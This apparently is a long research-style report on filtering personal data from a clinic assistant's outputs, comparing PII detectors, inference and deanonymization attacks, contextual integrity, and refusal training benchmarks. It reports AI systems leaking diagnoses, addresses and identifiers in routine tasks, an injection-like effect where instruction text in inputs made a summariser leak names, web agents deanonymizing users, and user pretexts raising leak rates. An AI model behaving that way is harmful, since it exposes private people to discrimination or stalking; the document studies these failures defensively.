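Token by token, the top choices are "beginning of a name" and then "ordinary text", which is an impossible pair because the name never ends. Privacy Filter instead compares whole sequences and allows only valid ones. "Beginning, end" scores 0.80 × 0.45 = 0.36, while "complete name, ordinary text" scores 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05. The first is the best valid sequence, so the software masks the full name. (The real calculation also includes adjustable terms for moving from one label to the next. Operators can change these to mask more text and miss less, or the reverse.)

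The list of eight kinds is fixed, so an operator can't make Privacy Filter detect ports or ward codes without training it further on labelled examples. CTIGuardian's redactor is more flexible because adding a field only takes a new example in the prompt.

### Why the scores range from 0.96 to 0.45

Privacy Filter had a token-level F1 of 0.960 on PII-Masking-300k, a large set of artificial texts in six languages. OpenAI also reports 0.974 on a corrected version of the test. The correction removed about 10,000 of the detector's apparent false alarms after another model classified them as real personal data missing from the answer key. Human reviewers agreed in all 100 cases they checked. OpenAI did not correct the detector's apparent misses because the second model was less reliable on those, so the correction could only raise the score.

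The F1 fell to 0.545 on SPY, a set of artificial legal questions and medical consultations. OpenAI then trained Privacy Filter on part of SPY's training data and tested it again:

| Share of SPY's training data used | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | 0.795 | 0.545 |
| 1% | 0.888 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
| 10% | 0.963 | 0.960 | 0.962 |
| 50% | 0.983 | 0.982 | 0.983 |

Much of the initial shortfall arises because SPY counts only details about the person asking the question as personal data. If a patient mentions her sister's name and Privacy Filter flags it, SPY scores that as an error, although most clinics would want the name masked. The recall of 0.795 is more worrying because OpenAI attributes it to SPY's unusual account numbers, and every organisation has unusual numbers of its own.

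Outside tests of the untrained detector gave similar results. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran it on 32 benchmarks and counted a detection as correct only if its boundaries matched exactly. Its F1 was 0.464 on SPY's medical text and 0.453 on the legal text, with a recall of about 0.82 on both. Presidio's F1 was 0.273 on the medical text and 0.285 on the legal text. GPT-4o, a much larger model that Uppala prompted to list the personal data, reached an F1 of 0.702 on the medical text.

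Uppala's results are less encouraging about further training. He trained a different model, XLM-RoBERTa, on SPY's medical text, and even with all 3,592 training examples its F1 was only 0.477. Strict scoring can't explain the low figure, because he gave credit for partial overlaps. Shorter training might explain it, since Uppala made three passes over the data, while OpenAI's best result with 10% of the data came after 39 passes. A clinic that trains its own detector could end up near either figure, and it would have to label some of its own messages to find out which.

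Privacy Filter also makes many errors on forms. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (Sadani and Kumar, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.587, with a precision of 0.619 and a recall of 0.627, on 100 artificial payslips, invoices, tax forms and similar documents that came with the software. Dates caused 44.5% of the false alarms, and non-English addresses were the largest group of misses. The sample email in OpenAI's own announcement contains a similar false alarm, where the detector masks a product's launch date even though it identifies nobody.

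Sadani and Kumar mainly compared ways to replace the values the detector finds, such as using placeholders or realistic fake values. The choice of method made no difference to privacy. With every method, 24.9% of the true values remained in the text because the detector had not flagged them.

### How much depends on a clue

OpenAI also tested how far Privacy Filter relies on nearby words. It wrote about 1,200 short English examples of each of three kinds. In the first, a clue comes just before the value, as in "This is my home landline number: 442 222 47571". In the second, the clue comes just after, and in the third the value stands alone. These are the recall figures for six of the eight types, and for all eight together:

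| Type of item | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.962 |
| Names | 0.994 | 0.955 | 0.885 |
| Account numbers | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.797 |
| Phone numbers | 0.919 | 0.574 | 0.318 |
| Dates | 0.894 | 0.496 | 0.220 |
| Addresses | 0.414 | 0.368 | 0.214 |
| All eight types | 0.863 | 0.705 | 0.584 |

The detector needs almost no context to recognise email addresses because they contain an @ sign. It relies heavily on context for phone numbers, and it missed about two thirds of those that appeared without any. A regular expression catches many of the same numbers because it ignores the surrounding words. Replacing the pattern filter with a learned detector would therefore create new gaps.

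The clue also has to be close to the data it identifies. In another test, the writer says early in a chat that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number, then gives the number under that name much later. Recall fell as the distance grew. OpenAI suspects that the training data had too few examples like this, but the model's design probably matters too. Each of its eight layers uses at most 128 tokens on either side, so information can travel no more than 8 × 128 = 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. Privacy Filter accepts texts of up to 128,000 tokens, but a clue on page one can't help it label a number on page ten.

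Unusual formatting reduces detection accuracy less consistently. OpenAI tested values written in nine forms that ordinary patterns would mostly miss. Recall ranged from 0.63 to 0.98 and was below 0.70 for three forms. Precision was as low as 0.27 for one form, because fragments of the altered values looked like names.

Recall also varied by language. When a clue came before the value, recall was 0.956 in English but between 0.715 and 0.821 in eleven other languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The model card also gives 0.863 for what appear to be the same English examples, so the two tests probably count hits differently. Uppala found a much wider gap on a benchmark of names in encyclopedia-style text, with an F1 of 0.397 in English and 0.027 in Ukrainian. This benchmark may understate the detector's ability because OpenAI designed it to leave public figures alone, but that applies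 to the English texts too.

### When the text is messy

People often write to a clinic without capitals or punctuation. Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared three tools on 100 tidy texts and 560 messy ones, which contained typos, slang, abbreviations or a mix of languages. The tools were spaCy's language-processing model, Presidio, and Qwen2.5-3B, a small general-purpose language model that they prompted to list the personal data. This is the recall on the messy texts:

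| Type of item | spaCy | Presidio | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.777 |
| Social Security numbers | – | 1.000 | 0.922 |
| IP addresses | – | 1.000 | 0.863 |
| Phone numbers | – | 0.763 | 1.000 |
| Card numbers | – | 0.700 | 0.543 |
| Places | 0.457 | 0.457 | 0.471 |

The language model, Qwen, missed 22.3% of names, while Presidio caught every Social Security number. Qwen did slightly worse on the tidy texts, where it missed 26.7% of names, so messiness doesn't explain the misses. Qwen is very small by current standards, and Zafar and Nowaczyk gave it no examples to follow. The large models in the REDACT benchmark did far better than Presidio.

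Two of Qwen's low scores matter less for privacy than they seem to. It often labelled card numbers as Social Security numbers and tended to treat a city as part of a longer street address. Zafar and Nowaczyk counted both as misses, but a filter that masks whatever the model flags would still have hidden the text. A more serious problem is that 2.5% of Qwen's answers to the messy texts were too malformed for software to read. Unless the system is set to hold back the message when that happens, the whole message goes out unmasked.

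Another weakness of prompted models is that the text they check can affect how they behave. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) reports a test on Clio, a system that Anthropic uses to summarise conversations without revealing who took part. Ambiguous names leaked into the summaries up to four times as often when the text happened to contain something that read like an instruction. A patient who writes "please keep my name on everything" might have the same effect without intending an attack.

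Zafar and Nowaczyk recommend running all three kinds of tool and masking whatever any of them flags. If spaCy misses 4.9% of names and Qwen misses 22.3%, and their misses are unrelated, both would miss about 1.1%. In the worst case, Qwen would miss every name that spaCy does, and the figure would stay at 4.9%. This approach would also mask every tool's false alarms.

### Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate

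Most of these tests use texts full of personal data, but most real messages contain none. A detector can do well on such a test and still raise far too many false alarms in use, for the same reason the broad port rule does.

Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, therefore compared detectors' recall at a fixed false-alarm rate. At Cisco, they built a small detector for twelve kinds of structured identifier and ran it and three larger detectors on 100,000 real chatbot conversations. They set each detector's threshold separately for each kind of identifier, so that it raised false alarms for that kind in no more than 0.1% of conversations.

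Even that rate is high for rare items. Phone numbers appeared in 0.41% of the conversations. With a recall of 0.9, precision would be about 79%, so roughly one flag in five would be wrong. For an item that appears in one conversation in 10,000, precision would be only 8%.

At this setting, the Cisco detector had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons. On one benchmark it caught 97.6% of card numbers, while the two competing detectors that cover card numbers caught 68.5% and 56.8%. It is also about ten times as fast as Privacy Filter. Unlike Presidio, it flags a number that the text presents as a card number even if it fails the checksum, so it could catch a card number that a model has reproduced with one wrong digit.

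These results depend heavily on whose definition of personal data the labels follow. Hsu and Berlin had a language model relabel both benchmarks using definitions they wrote themselves. Against the original labels, the detector led in 9 of the 14 comparisons with the same outputs, and its recall on Social Security numbers dropped from 0.923 to 0.237.

The main disagreement is about values that the surrounding text doesn't identify. One benchmark's original labels mark the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number. Hsu and Berlin's labels don't, because nothing in the sentence mentions a passport, and they reasonably argue that a detector can't be expected to guess. In a sample of such disputes, the judgments of two other language models matched the new labels about 70% of the time. But if the code really is someone's passport number, a thief can use it just as easily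 without the word "passport" beside it. The new labels remove these cases from the score, but a detector that misses them would still let the values leak.

### Do better detectors solve the problem?

Learned detectors solve a good part of the problem. In the clinic's draft reply, the patient number follows the words "patient no.", the kind of clue that helps them most. The phone number has only a bracket in front of it, but the pattern filter covers it. A clinic that ran a learned detector alongside its pattern filter would have a good chance of masking both numbers and Adeyemi's name without a list of every patient.

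The patient number is the least certain of them. Privacy Filter might treat it as an account number. The Cisco detector has a category for patient numbers, but that category is one of three that Hsu and Berlin couldn't test against the other detectors. To be confident, the clinic would need to label a few hundred of its own messages and measure recall on them. OpenAI likewise advises users to test Privacy Filter on their own text and to keep human reviewers for medical work.

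Better detection still wouldn't determine whose details to mask. The reply should keep the name of the man it is addressed to and remove Adeyemi's, though both are private people. Training on SPY could make this worse, because its labels train a detector to mask details about the person asking and leave everyone else's unmasked. Even with an F1 of 0.962, such a detector would mask the recipient's name and keep Adeyemi's.

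Masking the three identifiers also wouldn't address the remark about antiretrovirals. None of Privacy Filter's eight categories or the Cisco detector's twelve covers it.

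## Disclosures that contain no recognisable identifier

An output can reveal someone's illness without containing a name, a number or anything else a detector is built to match. Better detectors would catch some of these disclosures, but no filter that reads only the output can catch them all without also blocking legitimate messages, because whether a sentence is a leak can depend on who reads it.

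The clinic's assistant could make such a disclosure in three ways. It could reword a fact. If the clinic puts "HIV" on its word list, the assistant can still reveal Adeyemi's diagnosis by writing that her "antiretrovirals have kept the virus undetectable". It could also combine harmless details. "Another patient, a retired ferry captain who teaches the Sunday swimming class, had the same infection" names nobody, but in a small town only one person may fit. It could also send a true statement to the wrong recipient. "Ruth Adeyemi takes dolutegravir once a day" is routine in a message to her doctor, but sending it to her employer would disclose that she has HIV, which dolutegravir treats.

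### Why blocking exact text is not enough

A developer could try to prevent a model from repeating memorised text by blocking everything that appears in the training data. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduces such a filter, called MemFree. Before the model adds a token, MemFree checks whether that token would complete a run of ten tokens stored from the training data. If so, the model has to pick a different token, so no stored run can appear in the output.

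The models still produced close copies. They misspelled a word, changed the spacing or wrote "&" for "and", then carried on with the memorised passage. Many of these copies were lists of numbers. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had the same weakness in its filter against copying public code. When the researchers gave it the start of a famous function with French variable names, it completed the function in the same style.

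Counting close copies as well as exact ones as much as doubled the number of memorised passages found, although Ippolito and colleagues warn that their similarity score may count too many or too few. MemFree gave some protection by making the output less similar to the training text. It would protect a phone number better than a diagnosis, because a phone number is of little use with several digits changed, while a model can put a diagnosis in many different words.

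### Facts that a reader can infer

A reader may also work out a fact that the text doesn't state in any wording. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it for attributes such as age, income and location. In one of their examples, a commuter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. Its first guess was right for 85.5% of the attributes. (The researchers wrote the answer key by reading the profiles themselves, so GPT-4 may have shared some of their mistakes.)

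A commercial Microsoft tool then masked the places, dates, ages, organisations and other details it could find. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. For the attributes that human readers had found easiest, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9%. For the hardest, it fell only from 69.2% to 61.5%, but this is weak evidence because the figures match 9 and 8 correct answers out of 13. Masking clearly helps when the text states a fact outright, but GPT-4, which is now a very old model, still got more than half of the locations right.

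*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests text that the model writes itself, as an assistant answering routine messages for a user, such as a question about a hotel booking. The assistant's memory included records that pointed to one sensitive attribute, which the task didn't require it to reveal. In the main example, the reply asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies. It doesn't mention diabetes, but the travel coordinator who reads it could easily guess that the user is diabetic.

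Another model played the recipient and made up to three guesses about the writer. To allow for lucky guesses, the researchers repeated the test without the sensitive records and subtracted the rate at which the recipient still named the attribute. They also ran everything again with a privacy instruction telling the assistant to include only the personal details the recipient needed.

| Model | Reply names the attribute | Recipient infers it | Reply names it, with privacy instruction | Recipient infers it, with privacy instruction |
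|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

With the instruction, the first three models almost never named the attribute, but the recipient could infer it in 16% to 25% of cases. Each case covers five replies and counts as a leak if any of them revealed the attribute, so the rate for a single reply would be lower.

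Some disclosures count as inferred rather than named only because the word list is short. A longer list would catch a reply that mentions insulin or a kosher meal. But the clues to pregnancy included "aisle seat" and "fully cooked food", and a filter that blocked those phrases would also block ordinary travel requests.

Masking the assistant's memory didn't solve the problem either. GPT-6.1 Sol revealed the attribute almost as often when Huang and colleagues removed the attribute's name from the records but left the other details. With the privacy instruction, the recipient's first guess was right in 20.6% of cases, compared with 21.0% when the records named the attribute.

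### Identifying a person from harmless details

A filtered reply is a piece of masked text, so research on masked documents gives some idea of what it can still reveal. (A reply is usually shorter, though, and offers fewer clues.)

In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) masked a set of patient descriptions with Microsoft's Azure tool for removing personal data. They then searched for each patient's record using three reworded facts from it. The search found the right record 79% of the time, compared with 92% without masking. They also estimated that 74% of the original information was still available after masking. The same measure gave 85% for the unmasked text, so masking lowered it by about 11 percentage points.

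The descriptions come from exam questions for US doctors, which probably contained few names to remove. A real attacker also might not know three facts from a patient's file. But the result was similar for real ChatGPT conversations, where the search found 82% of masked conversations and 97% of unmasked ones.

Finding a person on the open web is harder than finding a record in a known collection. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, handles and personal links, and gave the result to an AI agent with web search. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person for 25, at $1 to $4 per profile. All the users had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, so they were probably easier to find than people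 who try to stay anonymous. In a harder test on interviews that Anthropic had redacted and published, the agent appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists, but the researchers had no confirmed identities to check the matches against.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, measured how much masking protects against such agents. They generated 822 interviews from public facts about real people and removed all personal names. The five best model setups each identified between 47% and 48% of the people. Without web search, three open models identified 15% to 28% from what they had learned in training.

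Wen and Li then took 143 interviews in which at least one of twelve setups had identified the person, and masked them with Presidio, which changed 0.42% of the characters. The setups' average success rate fell only from 75.1% to 62.0%, and at least one setup still succeeded on 85.3% of the interviews. The names had already been removed, so the identifying information was mostly in ordinary phrasing, such as a job described together with a project and a period of years. Everyone in the test had discussed their work publicly on Reddit, so these rates don't apply to people with little about them online.

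The same experiments produced outputs that identified people without naming them. When Wen and Li instructed the models not to identify anyone, the models withheld the name in 989 responses, but 58% of those responses still described the person in detail. One described a research fellow in biochemical engineering at two named institutions who held an unusual type of lectureship. A filter for personal names would miss that description, which a reader could enter into a search engine.

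### Wrong guesses

Many of the model's guesses are right, and an attacker can often tell which ones. For six of the setups that Wen and Li tested with web search, 89% to 97% of the names that the model gave with high confidence were correct.

Wrong guesses also cause harm, to a different person. In 81.6% of the cases where the right name appeared in the search results but the model chose another answer, it named a specific person unconnected to the interview. Likewise, an employer who wrongly concludes that a worker has HIV may treat him as badly as if it were true.

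### Contextual integrity

The theory of contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum proposed in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), offers an answer to the related objection that agents with web search only find facts that are already public. It ties privacy to the norms of particular settings, such as medicine or work, instead of dividing information into public and private. Norms of appropriateness cover what information is fitting to reveal in a setting, and norms of distribution cover how it may pass from one party to another. Breaking either kind violates contextual integrity, as Zimmer (2005) explains in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*.

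In a later article, *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), Nissenbaum describes every flow of information by five features: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the terms on which it passes. Nobody can judge a flow without knowing all five. For the sentence about Adeyemi's medicine, they are:

| Feature | Message to her doctor | Message to her employer |
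|---|---|---|
| Sender | The clinic | The clinic |
| Recipient | The doctor treating her | The company she works for |
| Subject | Ruth Adeyemi | Ruth Adeyemi |
| Type of information | Medication | Medication |
| Terms | In confidence, for her treatment | None that she agreed to |

Privacy in this sense isn't secrecy. The doctor's message involves no loss of privacy at all, even though it contains sensitive health data.

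The same comparison applies to facts that are already public. Nissenbaum's example is court records, which anyone could once read by going to the courthouse. Putting them online changes who receives them and on what terms, even though the text is identical. Lermen and colleagues describe a similar change for anonymous accounts, whose owners relied on tracing being too much work. An agent that does the work for a few dollars removes that protection. It also reveals who wrote the posts, which wasn't public before.

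Inferred facts are harder to handle. Nissenbaum asks whether the norm that permits sharing a fact is enough to govern what others infer from it. A hotel may properly learn that a guest wants a fridge, but that norm presumably isn't enough to govern the inference that she has diabetes, since she agreed to tell the hotel about the fridge and not about her health.

### One sentence, two recipients

Contextual integrity leads to a general argument against filters that read only the output:

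1. Such a filter gives the same verdict whenever it receives the same string.
2. Some strings are proper for one recipient and improper for another.
3. Therefore, for any such string, the filter makes a mistake in at least one of the two cases.

Suppose the string is "Ruth Adeyemi takes dolutegravir once a day." If the filter allows it, her employer can learn that she has HIV. If the filter blocks it, her doctor may prescribe something that interacts badly with the drug. Blocking the sentence at random, with probability $q$, doesn't help. The filter then wrongly blocks a message to her doctor with probability $q$ and wrongly allows one to her employer with probability $1 - q$, so the two error rates always add up to 1.

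Better detection can't solve this, because the filter doesn't receive the information it would need to tell the two messages apart. A detector that recognised every medicine without error would still have to treat both messages alike. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, likewise argue that nobody can write a specification for redacting private information from free text, because deciding what to redact requires additional context.

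A filter must make mistakes if both kinds of message occur, but those mistakes may be rare. If 99 out of every 100 messages containing such a sentence go to the patient's own doctor, a filter that passes them all wrongly passes one in 100. If the software can send messages only to that doctor, the filter makes no such mistakes. But the clinic's assistant writes to many patients, so one patient's details can end up in a reply to another.

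### Giving the filter the context

A filter that has the recipient's identity can pass the sentence to the doctor and block it for the employer, so the first premise no longer applies. Some of this is easy to build, because the software has each message's destination and the clinic has records of who treats whom. A rule that allowed a patient's name only in messages to that patient or her care team would have caught the draft about Adeyemi.

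The rule would fail on the retired ferry captain, though, because his description contains no name to look up. To handle cases like his, the filter must work out whom a sentence is about, what it implies (for example, that someone taking dolutegravir has HIV), and what the recipient already knows or could find online.

The filter also needs the terms, which may not be in any database. Adeyemi might have told a nurse that her sister is the only family member who may hear her test results. Even with all the facts, the filter has to determine whether the disclosure is acceptable, and people disagree about such questions.

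A filter that could do all this would need contextual privacy, the ability to judge what is appropriate to share in a given context. *Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability in language models with the benchmarks PrivacyLens and CIMemories. Supplying the context doesn't guarantee good judgement. The assistants that Huang and colleagues tested were given the incoming message and told not to overshare, but each still disclosed the sensitive attribute in at least 16% of cases.

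## What refusal training teaches a model about personal data

Refusal training changes the model itself, which has the whole conversation and any retrieved documents available as it writes. In principle, it could therefore prevent disclosures that no filter of finished text can recognise, such as the remark about Adeyemi's antiretrovirals. In practice, it mainly teaches models to decline requests that look harmful. This works fairly well when a stranger openly asks for someone's home address, but much less well when personal data comes up in an ordinary task, such as drafting a letter, unless someone has told the model what to leave out.

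### How the training works

Refusal training usually starts with fine-tuning on example refusals, such as "I can't help you locate her" in reply to "Find out where my ex-girlfriend lives now". The training data also has to include many ordinary requests with helpful answers, or the model would learn to refuse everything.

Preference training usually comes next. People, or another model, compare two answers to a request $x$ and pick the better one. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score $R$. The training adjusts the scores until this formula predicts the choices as well as possible:

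$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(x,\,y_1) - R(x,\,y_2))}}$$

If a refusal scores 2 points more than an answer that gives the address, for example, it should win about 88% of comparisons. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. (Some methods skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly. Researchers have also used such pairs to make memorised names less likely.)

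Neither step gives the model a written rule about privacy. The model picks up whatever features of a request tend to go with refusals in the examples. In a toy version with two features and invented weights, the chance of a refusal might be

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,4 - 3a - 4h}},$$

where $a$ is 1 if the request asks for a private person's contact details and $h$ is 1 if it mentions a hostile purpose. Both are 0 otherwise.

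- A user who wants an address in order to confront someone gets a refusal 95% of the time.
- A user who asks for the address without giving a reason gets one 27% of the time.
- A user who wants help rewording a letter that contains the address gets one 2% of the time.

The letter contains the address, but no training example connected letters containing addresses with refusals. The developer could make the model stricter by giving $a$ a larger weight, but the model would then also refuse more often when a nurse needs a patient's phone number. A real model has far more features than this, and nobody can list them.

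### Refusing, withholding and not holding the data

Suppose someone at the clinic asks the assistant for Ruth Adeyemi's phone number. The model can refuse. If the number is incidental to a larger task, the model can leave it out and do the rest. Or the model may not have the number, because it was in neither the training data nor the context.

A tester can't always tell whether a model has memorised someone's personal data, because the model may write "I don't have that information" either way. Researchers have shown that aligned models can retain memorised personal data that they normally withhold.

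The man who asked the clinic about his blood test deserved an answer, so a refusal would have been a mistake. The draft should have read "Yes, March is fine" and left out the sentence about Adeyemi. Training examples that pair a bad request with a flat refusal teach the model little about withholding one sentence while still answering the question.

OpenAI has moved away from flat refusals for a related reason. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that training focused on refusals can be brittle when a user's intent is unclear. OpenAI now uses safe-completions, a training method that grades the answer instead of the request and rewards the model for being as helpful as the safety policy allows. OpenAI reports that this made GPT-5 safer and more helpful than o3, an earlier model that it trained to refuse. In principle, the method can teach a model to withhold a single item of personal data,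 but only if the policy counts that item as unsafe and the grader has enough context to recognize it.

### Direct requests for someone's details

Refusal training has worked well on requests that company policy plainly forbids. The GPT-5 card describes a test of such requests, with two categories for personal data. According to OpenAI, its recent models are close to perfect on the test as a whole, and the small differences between GPT-5 and o3 on personal data were probably noise. OpenAI considered the test too easy to be informative and planned to stop publishing it.

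The harder replacement test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is less useful for judging privacy because it has no category for personal data. Its eight categories include hate, self-harm and gore. The August update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), uses the same eight.

More general results suggest that the newest models are better at declining what they should. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol across the safety tests and was less likely to refuse harmless requests. Astra scored 99.99% on tests in which users try to override the developer's instructions. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes tests in which an attempt to track or monitor someone unfolds over several messages. Sonnet 5 performed about as well as its predecessor overall, but tended to raise concerns about the purpose of a request earlier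 in the conversation.

Some assistants have failed to refuse even the most direct requests for personal data. In December 2025, the news site Futurism reported giving xAI's chatbot Grok the names of 33 people who weren't public figures, each followed by the word "address". Grok returned correct, current home addresses for ten of them.

### When nothing in the request looks harmful

The main objection to refusal training concerns leaks that occur without a direct request for personal data, so good results on direct requests don't answer it. If refusals depend on signs of harmful intent, and many leaks happen in tasks without such signs, the training won't prevent those leaks.

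Models can leak personal data during harmless tasks. In June 2025, The Guardian reported that a man asked WhatsApp's AI assistant for a rail company's helpline and received a stranger's mobile number. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, said that the number was publicly available and began with the same five digits as the helpline. The model may have produced it by mistake while generating the helpline number. Either way, a request for a company's helpline gives a model no reason to refuse.

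Huang and colleagues' experiment with routine messages shows the same thing more systematically. No one asked for the user's illness or religion, but without a privacy instruction, all five assistants sometimes stated such details outright.

It is harder to show that the missing signs of harm cause the leaks. A researcher would have to keep the personal data the same and change only how the request looks, as Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) tried to do in *SSP-Bench*.

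### Six tasks on the same documents

SSP-Bench generates new test questions on safety and privacy so that models can't have memorised the answers. For the privacy part, Deniz and colleagues took the artificial medical consultations and legal questions in SPY and filled them with invented names, phone numbers, addresses and other identifiers. They turned these documents into 5,000 prompts covering six kinds of task and tested 24 models on them. An answer counted as a leak if it contained an exact match for any of the targeted values.

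No model withheld the data in more than 53.9% of cases, and the average was 33.4%. The leak rates differed enormously between tasks:

| Task | Average of 24 models | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the document | 93.9% | 56.1% | 93.4% | 98.0% |
| Extract an item from it | 89.7% | 90.0% | 84.3% | 98.8% |
| Summarise it | 88.6% | 54.3% | 86.6% | 99.8% |
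| Answer an indirect question | 71.8% | 66.6% | 20.3% | 99.5% |
| Remove the personal data | 40.6% | 1.8% | 0.2% | 99.9% |
| Answer a database-style request | 14.9% | 7.6% | 0.0% | 64.7% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best overall score and Qwen3.5-4B the worst. GPT-5 mini (labeled "GPT-5" in the paper) never leaked personal data in response to a database-style request, but did in 93.4% of paraphrases. OpenAI trained all its GPT-5 models with safe-completions, a method based on judging the answer instead of the request. This evidently didn't teach GPT-5 mini to drop identifiers from a paraphrase.

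Deniz and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing, summarising and similar requests get through because they show no sign of harmful intent. They think the database-style requests succeed less often because their structured format triggers a privacy policy in the model.

The exact-match rule makes errors in both directions. In one example, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave out a phone number with hyphens added, and the rule counted the answer as safe. When another language model rescored all the answers, Claude's share of safe answers fell from 53.9% to 44.4%. The rule can also count safe answers as leaks, because Qwen's models print their reasoning before the answer. When told to remove personal data, they often listed the identifiers in the reasoning and then replaced every one in the final text. That is a leak only if the reader can see the reasoning.

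Qwen's scores are still low after rescoring, though. The five Qwen models gained only 4 to 7 percentage points, while the removal task seems to account for about 17 points of the total. The two methods scored 94.3% of all answers the same way, so the choice between them hardly affects the overall result.

### Is it a leak to repeat the user's own document?

The example prompts in the paper's appendix raise a more serious doubt. In an extraction task, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) tells the model only that it is a helpful assistant. The user pastes in a medical message from a "Joseph Rhodes" and asks for the phone number in it. Returning the number isn't a leak, because the user already has the whole message.

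The paraphrasing and summarising tasks are a little different, because people often write summaries for somebody else. A doctor who pastes in a patient's message might want a version to show to students. Software might paste in a document that the summary's reader has never seen. In those cases, a careful assistant would leave out the phone number or at least ask. But if nobody mentions the students, the model's input doesn't show that the summary is for them, and another doctor may want it for the patient's own file, where the name has to stay.

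A model that refused every request would score 100% on this test. So the 93.9% for paraphrasing measures how often models leave in identifiers that nobody told them to remove, not how often they reveal information given in confidence. The figure still matters to an organisation that plans to share summaries and assumes the model will remove identifiers from them.

Failures on the other two tasks are much more clearly leaks. A user who asks for personal data to be removed clearly doesn't want it in the output, and may publish the result. In the database task, the system prompt imposes a strict privacy policy, and the model may "under no circumstances" disclose personal data to any third party. Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, still disclosed the data 84.9% of the time.

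That system prompt also undermines the comparison between tasks. GPT-5 mini's results were 0.0% on database-style requests and 93.4% on paraphrases, but these tasks differed both in how the request looked and in whether the model was told to withhold the data. The instruction is the simpler explanation for the gap. To separate the two effects, Deniz and colleagues would have to run all six tasks with the same system prompt.

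### What a protective instruction changes

*VisualLeakBench* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) varied only the instruction, giving four models the same images first without and then with a protective system prompt. Each of the 500 images showed a sticky note with one invented item of personal data, such as a password or a date of birth. The user claims to have found the note, says "This is MY personal information", and asks for help reading the handwriting. Wang and colleagues repeated the test on 25 real screenshots.

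| Model | Synthetic images | With protective prompt | Real images | With protective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 74.4% | 2.2% | 44.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.6% | 60.6% | 50.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.2% | 0% | 24.0% | 0% |
| Grok-4 | 20.4% | 0% | 16.0% | 0% |

The request was the same each time, so the instruction must have caused the drop from 74.4% to 2.2%. Claude 4 could recognise and withhold the personal data, but it didn't do so by default.

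Gemini 3 Flash is the exception. The prompt didn't change its leak rate on the sticky-note pictures, but it eliminated leaks on the real images and when the researchers supplied the notes as plain text. Wang and colleagues conclude that something about the sticky-note pictures stops the instruction from working. A technical fault that kept the prompt from reaching the model in that run could also explain the identical rates. The result on real images is encouraging, but with only 24 pictures, the true leak rate could be as high as about 14%.

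Refusals in the test also evidently depended on the kind of data, not only on signs of harmful intent. With the same request each time, GPT-5.2 read out every date of birth and 85.7% of phone numbers, but only 1.4% of Social Security numbers, 2.0% of card numbers and no access keys. Wang and colleagues suggest that its safety training may have included refusals for those particular formats rather than teaching a general idea of privacy. If so, the model is strictest with some of the values that a pattern filter already catches best, such as Social Security and card numbers, and gives dates of birth very little protection.

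In 331 of its 372 leaks (89%), Claude 4 instead disclosed the data and then added a warning about sharing it. A scorer who looked for cautious language first would have put its leak rate at about 28% instead of 74.4%. The warning may help a human reader, but it doesn't protect the data if software passes the answer straight to someone else.

The reason a user gives for a request also affects how often a model leaks personal data, but the effect varies by model. On a sample of 96 images, Claude 4 leaked data 86.5% of the time when the user claimed to be unable to read their own handwriting, but 38.5% when the user claimed to be the data's owner and to need it for compliance. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 36.5% to 53.1% between the same two claims, and reached 72.9% when the user claimed to have a visual impairment. Grok-4's rate stayed at 18.8% throughout, which may partly reflect poor reading,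 because Wang and colleagues counted incomplete transcriptions as safe, and in one case Grok left out some of the digits.

As with SSP-Bench, some of these "leaks" may be appropriate. If the user is telling the truth, the note is theirs, and refusing to read it to someone with a visual impairment is unkind and unhelpful. But a thief could tell the same story to have a stolen password read out. The picture and the words would be identical, so no amount of refusal training could make the model respond correctly every time.

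### Contact details that someone has published

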